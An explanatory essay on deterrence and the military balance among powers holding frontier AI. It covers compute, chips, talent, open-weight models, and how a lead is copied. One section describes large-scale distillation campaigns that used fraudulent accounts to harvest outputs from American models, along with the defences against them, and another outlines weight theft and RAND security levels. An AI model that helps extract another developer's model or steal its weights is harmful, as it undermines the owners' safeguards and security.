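# Deterrence and the military balance when several powers have frontier AI

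## What does it mean for several powers to balance and deter one another with AI?

Deterrence is the use of threats and assurances to keep a rival from doing something it has not yet done. States practised it long before anyone had a theory of it, and most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had to persuade the other not to start a nuclear war. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date, bears on nearly everything an armed force does, from intelligence and planning to weapons research and attacks on computer networks. Several governments want it, and a rival can copy some of its parts. Several states may therefore have it at once, which raises the questions of how strong they would be relative to one another and what would still stop them from attacking.

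### Poles and balances

Scholars of international relations describe the distribution of power by counting poles. A pole is a state or bloc strong enough that every other major power must plan against it. A bloc is a group of states that share access to frontier AI or plan their defence together. The Cold War had two poles. Most scholars call the 1990s unipolar, with the United States as the only pole. A system with three or more poles, like Europe's before 1914, is multipolar. Scholars have long disagreed about which number is safest, and the theorist Kenneth Waltz argued for two.

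Advanced technology alone does not make a state a pole. The Netherlands has leverage because it is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, but other militaries do not focus on planning for war with the Dutch. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of which AI capabilities a state can control, draws on work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman about states that use their position at the hubs of global economic networks to coerce others. Frontier AI fits that pattern, with a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure behind them as the hub. A state can use such leverage to harm others, but to be a pole it also needs an economy and armed forces that can adopt the technology and outlast a fight over it.

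Adopting AI is harder than it sounds, so a state could own a frontier model and remain a second-rank military power. For *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures on behalf of OpenAI. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on assimilation, and compared a force that cannot absorb it to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". For now, the leaders in AI and in geopolitical power are roughly the same. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the United States and China as dominant in both, but allows that the world may become more multipolar, with states less clearly aligned to either.

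"Military balance" means the relative ability of two or more sides to win or deny a given military objective, so it depends on the objective. In the summer of 1940, for example, Germany had the strongest army in western Europe but could not get it across the English Channel to invade Britain.

### How deterrence works

The Channel is also a case of deterrence by denial, which means dissuading an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. The Luftwaffe had not won control of the air, the Royal Navy held the sea, and in September Hitler postponed the invasion indefinitely. Deterrence by punishment means dissuading an attack by threatening harm in return. In June 1943 President Roosevelt warned publicly that the United States would retaliate in kind if the Axis used poison gas. Germany had large stocks, including new nerve agents, but never used them on the battlefield, and historians usually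 count fear of retaliation among the reasons.

The political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows the economist Thomas Schelling in distinguishing deterrence from compellence, which tries to change behaviour already under way. President Kennedy attempted compellence in 1962 when he demanded that the Soviet Union take its missiles out of Cuba. On Schelling's account, a state that wants to deter a rival must communicate its threat clearly and direct it at something the rival values. The rival must believe that the state has the capability and the resolve to carry out the threat. The state must also reassure the rival that it can avoid punishment by holding back, since a rival that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

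Communication is the part of deterrence that governments most easily forget. In January 1950 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, described an American defence perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded in June, and the United States went to war. It had the capability and, as it turned out, the resolve, but it had not said so beforehand. Historians disagree about how much the speech influenced Stalin and Kim Il Sung. AI seems poorly suited to deterrent threats. Lonergan points out that its workings are opaque and that secrecy makes it hard to demonstrate. A punishment carried out at machine speed may also be impossible to halt once the rival gives way, in which case a promise to stop is worth little.

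Extended deterrence is a promise to deter attacks on an ally as well as on oneself. It is harder to believe than a promise to defend oneself, because the state must accept damage for someone else's sake. In 1961, Charles de Gaulle asked Kennedy whether he would really trade New York for Paris, and France kept building its own nuclear force. Theorists call de Gaulle's worry abandonment, the fear of being left alone in a war. Allies also fear entrapment, which is being drawn into someone else's war.

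A threat to retaliate deters only if the means of retaliation can survive a first attack. In 1941 the United States stationed B-17 bombers in the Philippines, hoping to deter Japan. A lecture from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) recounts that the aircraft were lined up for take-off, which made them an attractive target, and that a Japanese attack wrecked much of the force on the ground. The bombers lacked the ability to survive an attack and retaliate, which in nuclear forces is called second-strike capability.

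The classic statement of the problem comes from the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, who took on a journalist's claim that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, Wohlstetter put the chance of one surviving the attack at about one in a million. He listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear:

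1. operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents;
2. survive the enemy's attack;
3. make and communicate the decision to retaliate;
4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel;
5. get through the air defences;
6. destroy the target in spite of shelters and evacuation.

An attacker can study all six and concentrate on the weakest. So a state can match a rival's weapons without deterring it. The same should hold for AI. Two states with equally good systems could each still gain by striking first, and in that case a more even balance would be no safer than a lopsided one.

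Nuclear rivals can respond to mutual vulnerability in broadly two ways. Milne (2017) describes one as accepting that the balance will last and seeking only to keep secure second-strike forces. The other is to try to escape mutual vulnerability by staying clearly stronger than the rival, an approach called superiority-based deterrence.

When a state seeks superiority, or even just safety, the steps it takes make its rivals less safe. The rivals respond, and nobody ends up better off. Theorists call this the security dilemma. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) retells an example. President Reagan wanted a shield against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative. To Moscow, it looked like something the United States could hide behind after a first strike, when it would have to stop only the few Soviet missiles that survived. At Reykjavík in 1986, Reagan offered to share the technology.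 Gorbachev took the offer for a ruse, remarking that the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows.

AI could worsen the dilemma. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that an early lead could speed up further AI development and bring advantages in other technologies, quickly shifting the balance of power. States would then want assurances, and the paper distinguishes two. One is that AI development will leave the balance among major states roughly unchanged. The other, weaker and perhaps more attainable, is that no state's AI will undermine another's nuclear deterrent, even if the balance shifts. Either would be hard to verify from outside because, as Pruet and colleagues note, an adversary may find it essentially impossible to see advances made inside a small data centre.

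### What a frontier AI capability consists of

All this theory was developed for weapons that governments could count, and AI is harder to count. Lonergan cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who compares AI to electricity because it is a general-purpose technology that feeds into other capabilities and is not itself a military capability. An AI power owns a set of inputs, only some of which a rival can copy.

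| Part | What it is | Can a rival copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained model | Yes, exactly, if the rival gets the file |
| Training compute | The hardware capacity that produces the weights | No, but a rival that obtains the weights skips this cost |
| Inference compute | The hardware capacity that runs the trained model | No; it takes chips, buildings and electricity |
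| Data | The text, code, images and records from which a model learns | Largely, though the owner may keep the best of it private |
| Skilled staff | The people who design, train and adapt models | No, but a rival can hire them, and their methods go with them |

A rival can obtain a model without stealing its weights. Some developers publish the weights of their models, called open-weight models, for anyone to download. A rival can also make an approximate copy of a stronger model, without access to its weights, by training its own model on the stronger one's outputs. This method is called distillation.

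Even if copying gave every developer the same algorithms, or even the same source code, developers would still differ, mainly in computing power and data (Bostrom 2017). Since states and firms can buy computing power, influence over the result would follow existing wealth and power more closely than before. Shared code would therefore tend to preserve the established order, whereas a secret breakthrough by a small group might upset it.

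Inference compute has become more important since he wrote. In autumn 2024 developers began to release models that spend more computation on reasoning before they answer, and Pruet and colleagues observe that such a model can do many tasks at high effort that it cannot do at low effort. Two states with the same model weights therefore differ in capability if one has ten times as many chips. How much this difference matters is unsettled. Pruet and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether a nation with ten times an adversary's AI computing could make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace. They propose tracking a country's "National Inference Compute", the rate at which it can deliver model output of a given quality, and how long its government would need to redirect civilian computing to national purposes in an emergency. That delay could matter a good deal, because a country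 may have an enormous stock of chips in private hands but little of it ready in the first week of a war.

Skilled staff are the part of the AI stack that can choose to move to another country. *Sovereign by necessity?* treats the United States as notably exposed on this front, reporting that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has dropped by 89% since 2017, with an 80% decline in 2025 alone.

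### Three hopeful claims, and Bostrom's expectation

A hopeful view of a world with several AI powers holds that the spread of AI evens out military balances, that superiority then costs too much to be a basis for deterrence, and that alliances can adapt.

The military balance between AI powers will even out only if the capabilities rivals can copy matter more than the rest. Cyber conflict gives one reason to doubt that it will. The political scientist Rebecca Slayton has argued that the balance between cyber offence and defence depends on what it costs to build and manage organisational skill. *Sovereign by necessity?* applies this to frontier models, arguing that those costs fall unevenly, so well-resourced defenders may gain from AI while weaker states fall further behind.

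The claim about cost has a Cold War precedent. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, the US Air Force general Glenn Kent describes leading a study of every kind of programme for limiting the damage of a Soviet nuclear attack, including missile defences and fallout shelters. Kent's study found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any of these with a larger attack, at lower cost. American policy then moved towards a secure second strike. But the result owed much to the destructiveness of nuclear weapons, since a defence that lets through even a few warheads fails to protect the cities. It is an open question whether an attacker using AI would have the same cost advantage over a defender, and the argument that superiority is costly depends on the answer.

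Alliances can adapt only if a leading power shares enough with its allies, or protects them convincingly enough, to keep them. Bostrom notes that during the Second World War the United States worked on the atomic bomb with Britain and Canada but hid it from the Soviet Union, which was also its ally.

Bostrom himself expected one power to become dominant, which would make all three claims irrelevant. In his 2014 book, he considers whether superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in general, would leave one dominant power or many. A project that got far enough ahead would have what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. It could use this to form a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton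 could be a democratic world republic or a dictatorship.

Whether one power or several end up with strongly superhuman AI depends largely on the speed of the "takeoff" from human-level AI. If it takes days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts. If it takes many years, several projects go through it at the same time and the result is multipolar. Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies of the Cold War and found that the follower trailed the leader by between one month (human spaceflight) and 60 months (missiles with several independently aimed warheads), gaps longer than a fast takeoff but shorter than a slow one. The gap for the atomic bomb was 49 months.

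In a takeoff of intermediate speed, a six-month lead can become decisive. Suppose the takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months ahead. Progress is fairly slow for nine months. Then the AI begins to contribute more to its own improvement than its developers do, and it covers the remaining distance in three months. When the leader finishes, the follower is six months into its own takeoff and still three months short of the point where progress speeds up.

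Bostrom grants that imitation makes it harder for the leader to stay ahead, but he adds that a laggard may fall too far behind to use what it copies. A multipolar outcome would not reassure him in any case, because if some future technology favours attack over defence, the chance that somebody uses it grows with the number of independent actors who have it.

The most obvious historical test does not fit Bostrom's expectation very well. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and may have had a decisive military advantage. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both favoured launching or threatening a first strike. The United States instead proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch plan of 1946, which Stalin refused because he saw that other states could outvote him. Bostrom replies that conquest by nuclear war would have brought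 almost unthinkable losses, and that a much larger technological lead, one that let a state disarm all others without bloodshed, would be far more tempting. That may be right, but it means a lead must be much larger to count as decisive.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that foreign governments might fear for their country's survival even though it is deeply uncertain whether a decisive advantage from AI is technically possible. How they respond depends on how they expect AI to improve. Pruet and colleagues consider a state that is permanently behind. If capabilities rise gradually with resources, the state loses more by attacking the leader than by waiting. If it expects an abrupt jump that gives the leader a decisive advantage, it has a stronger reason to strike beforehand.

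## Who holds frontier AI, and how quickly is a lead copied?

At the end of 2026, the United States and China develop nearly all of the world's frontier AI, and the United States leads. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks models and hardware, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* charts Epoch's estimates of the computing power used to train frontier models, and the two countries account for nearly all of it.

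Strictly speaking, companies rather than governments hold frontier models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies against a changing group of dozens of Chinese firms. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, compares the roughly $3.3 billion that Washington put into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. A government cannot assume that its own companies will cooperate. The Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and designated the company a supply chain risk while US forces were using Claude in operations in Iran.

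### Chips, money and people

The American lead in chips is far larger than the lead in models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to estimate where AI computing capacity has gone since 2022, and puts 72% in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Segal's figures for large clusters in May 2025 are 75% and 15%. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese firms rent abroad. The ratios differ because the first covers chips by country, the second covers large clusters, and the third covers hardware available to the leading developers.

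The spending gap is also large. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the biggest American cloud companies will spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with about $102 billion for China's major firms.

The United States has tried to keep its wide lead over China in AI hardware. It began banning exports of high-end chips to China in 2022, and also works with allies to restrict exports of the machines that make them. IFP argues that the restrictions on machinery are why Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, cannot produce high-end chips at scale. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as the American designer Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated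 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Advanced chips reach China despite the export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's computing power. Some of the evidence comes from trade statistics. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of such exports. Epoch AI notes that US rules also generally permit Chinese firms to rent chips in foreign data centres. Still, it doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the American cloud companies.

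Talent is more evenly spread. By Segal's account, China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, many of whom then work in America. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin at US institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries and can offer less computing power for experiments. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports a steep fall in new arrivals to America, which can happen even while most researchers already there stay. If the fall lasts, the American advantage in talent will slowly shrink.

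China's other supposed advantage is that it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian accepts that cheap power helps China run less efficient chips, but it cannot make up for China's lack of advanced chips.

### The next tier

Other countries hold important parts of the supply chain without having a frontier model of their own.

| Country or bloc | Models | Chips and computing power | Talent |
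|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Every top model since 2023 | About 72% of AI computing capacity; designs the leading chips but relies on Taiwan to make most of them | Employs the largest share of top researchers |
| China | About seven months behind on average | About 10%; makes its own chips in limited numbers | Trains close to half of top researchers |
| France and the EU | Mistral, a French firm, is the main contender, behind the best Chinese models | Modest computing power; the Netherlands has ASML | Strong universities, but many graduates leave |
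| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind works from London under American ownership | Modest computing power | Strong for its size |
| Gulf states | Emirati and Saudi models, well behind | Money, energy and large data centres that use American chips | Recruits mostly from abroad |
| South Korea | Several domestic models, behind | Makes most of the advanced memory that AI chips need | Strong in hardware |
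| Japan | Smaller domestic models | Supplies machines and materials for chipmaking | Strong in hardware and robotics |
| India | Smaller domestic models | Imports its AI chips | A very large pool of engineers, many of them abroad |

Segal counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. He calls the AI world bipolar and doubts that the middle powers can change that. If frontier models keep needing huge amounts of capital and energy, and AI speeds up its own development, the followers may never catch up.

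Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil (2026) argue in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that how well these countries fare depends partly on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. If the gap is small, a country can do well by adopting whatever is available. If it is large and progress is fast, a country needs something the leader cannot do without, such as Korea's memory chips. The Gulf's data centres give it less leverage because they depend on American hardware and are in a region at war. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

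So two powers lead in frontier AI, the second a good deal weaker than the first, and others follow. Military power is distributed differently. Russia, for example, has the world's largest nuclear arsenal but no model near the frontier.

### How many months behind?

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. In October 2025 it had estimated a lag of three months. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese firm Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 159.4. These scores are rough, and Epoch's confidence intervals for Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) and GPT-5.5 Pro (156 to 167) overlap. The best open-weight models are now Chinese,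 and the seven-month figure for China is larger than the four-month one mainly because it averages over the period since 2023.

A model's cyber capability matters more to an armed force than its general score. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measured this capability in two ways in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its testers gave models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese firm Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier. The testers also ran models through simulated corporate networks. On one network, which requires 32 steps in sequence and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

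AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It treated the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI warned that the result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps it saw in April from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

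Later results suggest that matching the leading models takes months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, trails by six to seven months on a cyber version of the index. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber at its release but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months.

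Other reports make the gap between the US and China seem small. Stanford put it at 2.7% for March 2026 (The Next Web, 2026), and Bloomberg Intelligence estimated 6% for June (ChinaTechNews.com, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). China Daily reported around 3% for October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

The Stanford figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. Arena's scale works like chess ratings, so a model rated *d* points higher than another is expected to win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), or about 56% for a 39-point lead. The lead is 2.7% of the Chinese model's score, but that percentage is meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The ratings show that people chatting with the two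 models found them hard to tell apart, but the models could still differ widely in their ability to carry out a 20-hour cyberattack.

Measuring the lag in months also has problems. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* separates the backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from the forward-looking gap (how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier). Nearly all published estimates are backward-looking. A general planning for a war needs the forward-looking gap, which can be much longer if the leader has just made a jump. Release dates also mislead. ChinaTalk's analysis adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese firms tend to rush theirs out.

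### Why usable capability differs from a score

Benchmarks measure what a model can do in a test. An army or an intelligence service also needs enough hardware to run many copies, staff who can build tools around the model, and confidence that it will work on a long task in an unfamiliar setting.

A lagging model is good enough for some uses. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs from which Anthropic made its money. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per release. An attacker who can do that is dangerous even if someone else has a better model.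 Lagging models can also be cheaper to run. In AISI's tests, a long attempt at attacking a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model got less far.

A lead can also disappear before its holder has used it. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, points out that the US military builds specialised systems on top of commercial models, so a rival may copy a model before the Pentagon has finished integrating it. He wants the armed forces to have exclusive use of important new models for a period before public release.

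### Open release

A capability spreads most simply when its owner openly releases the complete trained model. Anyone can then adapt the model, remove its safeguards and keep it permanently. The developer keeps its training data, code and staff, and recipients still need to find hardware. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted its weights eleven days later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* describes K3 as the best open-weight model and likely the most capable Chinese one.

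Most leading Chinese firms release their best models for free download, so a country with no developer of its own can run a model four to seven months behind the frontier if it has the chips. This supply depends on a few companies' business plans. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says it is very hard to make money by giving models away, and puts the AI income of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Beijing could also tell the firms to stop. If releases ended for either reason, people could still use the models they had already downloaded.

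### Theft of weights

Theft, like open release, would transfer a model's weights, but it would take them from the frontier itself. A successful thief would avoid the months of lag and the cost of training, but would not gain the know-how to build the next model, so the stolen model would become outdated. As far as is publicly known, nobody has stolen the weights of a leading closed model, but weights have leaked. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online.

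The usual yardstick for protection is a 2024 study from the RAND Corporation, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop:

- SL1: amateurs;
- SL2: professionals who attack opportunistically;
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders;
- SL4: most operations by the leading cyber powers;
- SL5: the operations to which those powers give top priority.

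The RAND team thought that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably need help from governments.

For deterrence between major powers, the relevant security levels are SL4 and SL5, and the leading laboratories probably fall short of both. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said that the new standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes that targeted the company specifically. Judging from that published policy, Anthropic was probably at about SL3. Defences may have improved since, but no laboratory has publicly demonstrated SL4. It seems safest to assume that a major intelligence service could obtain a frontier model if it made that a priority.

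### Distillation, and the dispute over it

A rival can distill a stronger model by asking it questions and training on the answers, without breaking into its developer's systems. Distillation has become more valuable as American developers have come to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and learns from its successes. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that such techniques now use more than half of American firms' computing power, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A rival that trains on the finished answers avoids much of that trial and error. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

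A model trained on another model's answers is only a partial copy. It learns the skills those answers demonstrate and may do badly on other tasks. It doesn't necessarily acquire the original's safeguards, and imitation alone is a poor way to surpass the original.

IFP used the past relationship between computing power and capability to calculate that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power should give American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months, which would explain why the observed gap is roughly half as long. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the advantage in computing power, distillation helps China as much as cutting that advantage from sixteenfold to fourfold would. The estimate rests on thin evidence, mostly experiments like DeepSeek's. But if it is even roughly right, distillation undoes a good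 part of what chip controls achieve, and Osmonbekov (2026) reports that current export controls do not cover distillation.

In February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published evidence of campaigns by Chinese firms, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and alleged more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. ChinaTalk attributes roughly 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. In April a memorandum from the White House science office, quoted by CNAS (2026), described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". In June Anthropic wrote to senators alleging that Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake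 accounts*. By September Anthropic was alleging more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months, including 151 million from Alibaba. These totals should not be added together because the periods may overlap.

Moonshot was accused of distillation and of using restricted American chips in third countries. China's embassy called the accusations "entirely unfounded". The available evidence suggests distillation on a large scale, but most of the numbers come from one company, which sells a competing product and has asked the government for protection. We also can't tell from a count of messages how many were used in training or how much they helped. Chinese models are measurably similar to American ones, and some have introduced themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the web is full of chatbot output and any model trained on the web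 will pick some up. Anthropic's position as an accuser is also awkward, because in September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded about 500,000 books from pirate libraries to train its own models (Fortune, 2026).

The American firms have since tightened their defences. They hide their models' full reasoning and use software to spot attempts at extraction. Anthropic says that early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data harvested by 90–99%, at a possible cost of 5–7% of its revenue, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Coding is especially hard to protect because a customer has to receive the code and see which tools the model uses, and a rival can check the code by running it, without seeing the model's reasoning. Anthropic has also argued, in a statement on AI leadership in 2028, that closing the loopholes on both chips and distillation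 could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower end of that range is close to IFP's 13 months, while the upper end is nearly double.

### People, ideas and rediscovery

Researchers who change employers take with them knowledge of what failed, which is rarely published. That knowledge is less useful if the new employer has much less computing power, since a method that works with 100,000 chips may be of little use with 5,000. Ideas also spread through papers, gossip and suppliers. ChinaTalk reports that the best laboratories pay high prices for new datasets and training environments, which vendors sell more widely some months later for far less. Secrecy, high salaries and migration restrictions slow the spread of ideas, although migration restrictions can just as easily keep talent away from the leader.

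Sometimes a rival needs little more than the knowledge that something is possible. OpenAI previewed o1, the first prominent model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without disclosing how it worked. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* dates the first really capable open equivalent, DeepSeek-R1, to four months later, whereas matching GPT-4 with an open model had taken more than a year. Rediscovery gives the rival the method and the skill to extend it, which a copied file does not, but the rival needs chips to run its own experiments.

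According to Epoch AI, copying a leader's innovations or outputs mainly helps a follower catch up, while a follower could move ahead by finding better algorithms and data faster than the leader does. Chinese firms have made important discoveries, especially in efficiency. But Epoch's Anson Ho sees little reason to expect laboratories with less computing power to innovate faster than those with more, and published discoveries help both sides.

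If most of China's catching up depends on American models, its pace depends on how fast those models advance. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would be if American firms slowed down. ChinaTalk's analysis estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any help from American progress. By its reasoning, if American laboratories held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, and the American lead might hardly change.

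## Does the spread of frontier AI equalise military strength?

A rival that obtains a frontier model, or one a few months older, still has to do a good deal of work that has little to do with AI research before the model can help it win a battle. If an army wants a model to help it destroy mobile missile launchers, for example, its engineers must connect the model to satellite and drone imagery over networks that the enemy can't read. The model needs chips to run on, and communications fast enough to deliver an answer before the launcher moves. It will work better if engineers have trained it on pictures of real launchers under real camouflage, which an army collects mainly by fighting. An officer with the authority to order a strike has to see the answer and trust it. The crew then needs practice at this kind of attack and a missile or drone within range, so an army that has run out of missiles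 may be unable to hit the launchers the model finds.

Copying a model does not supply the other things a military needs to use it, and some of these, such as battlefield data, are as hard to get as the model. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had gathered two million hours of battlefield video from drone crews since 2022. A country at peace cannot easily collect similar data.

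CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs as well as people at a wide range of tasks. The study assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, but does not expect it to make the United States or China dominant automatically. A state with AGI must still apply it to specific valuable tasks, at a cost that compares well with the alternatives. A model that plans supply convoys slightly better than a staff officer helps little if the army is short of trucks. CNAS warns that converting AGI into power could sometimes prove unworkable. It also advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, so it evidently thinks a copy would be useful.

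### Absorbing a new technology

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), seeks to explain why some armed forces absorb new technology and others fail to. On his account, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to use it. Money is less of an obstacle when each unit is cheap and when civilian firms already make the technology for profit. Railways spread quickly across nineteenth-century Europe because merchants wanted to ship goods, so no army could keep an advantage in railways for long. Stealth aircraft, which have no civilian market, have spread slowly. Organisational change is hardest when a new way of fighting changes what members of a force see as its purpose, or threatens the standing of the people who run it.

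Horowitz applies the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), using the aircraft carrier as a warning. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but because it led the world in battleship warfare, it saw aircraft mainly as spotters for the guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, realised that a carrier could be a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union later spent decades trying to master carrier warfare and failed.

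Horowitz describes two possible futures for military AI. In the first, the useful applications are similar to commercial ones, so they spread fast, advanced armed forces have systems of about the same quality, and states go back to competing on quantity. In the second, the applications that matter most have no civilian counterpart. One candidate is software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Any system in the field also needs protection against jamming and deception, which an online shop does not. Fewer states could copy such applications, so the competition would stay among the leading military powers.

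He was writing about narrow AI, and two of his assumptions hold less well today. He expected that running a finished algorithm would take far less computing power than training it. That is still true for a single answer, but a great deal of hardware is needed for models that reason at length and for armed forces that want to run thousands of copies at once. He also expected military algorithms to be more distinct from commercial ones than they have turned out to be. Pruet and colleagues observe that the boundary is blurring as general systems take over specialised functions. The demand for hardware favours whoever has the chips, while the blurring helps military capability spread along with commercial models.

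The organisational half of the theory has held up better. In 1940 Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had a new way of combining them, and France fell in six weeks. Horowitz thinks the leading power is most at risk of failing to adapt, because its commanders have the most reason to be satisfied with what they already do. He gives the example of the US Navy, which had money for one new carrier drone. It chose an unmanned tanker to refuel its piloted jets and passed up an armed drone based on the X-47B, a demonstrator that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. The spread of AI could therefore overturn a military balance without making the powers equal.

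Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, thinks scholars focus too much on who invents a technology. In his view, the benefits of a general-purpose technology such as electricity arrive over decades and go to the country that spreads it most widely through its economy. Spreading it depends more on having many ordinary engineers than on having a few brilliant ones. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Allan Dafoe extend the argument to armed forces. Russia pioneered the use of electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for it to exploit electrification as Britain did.

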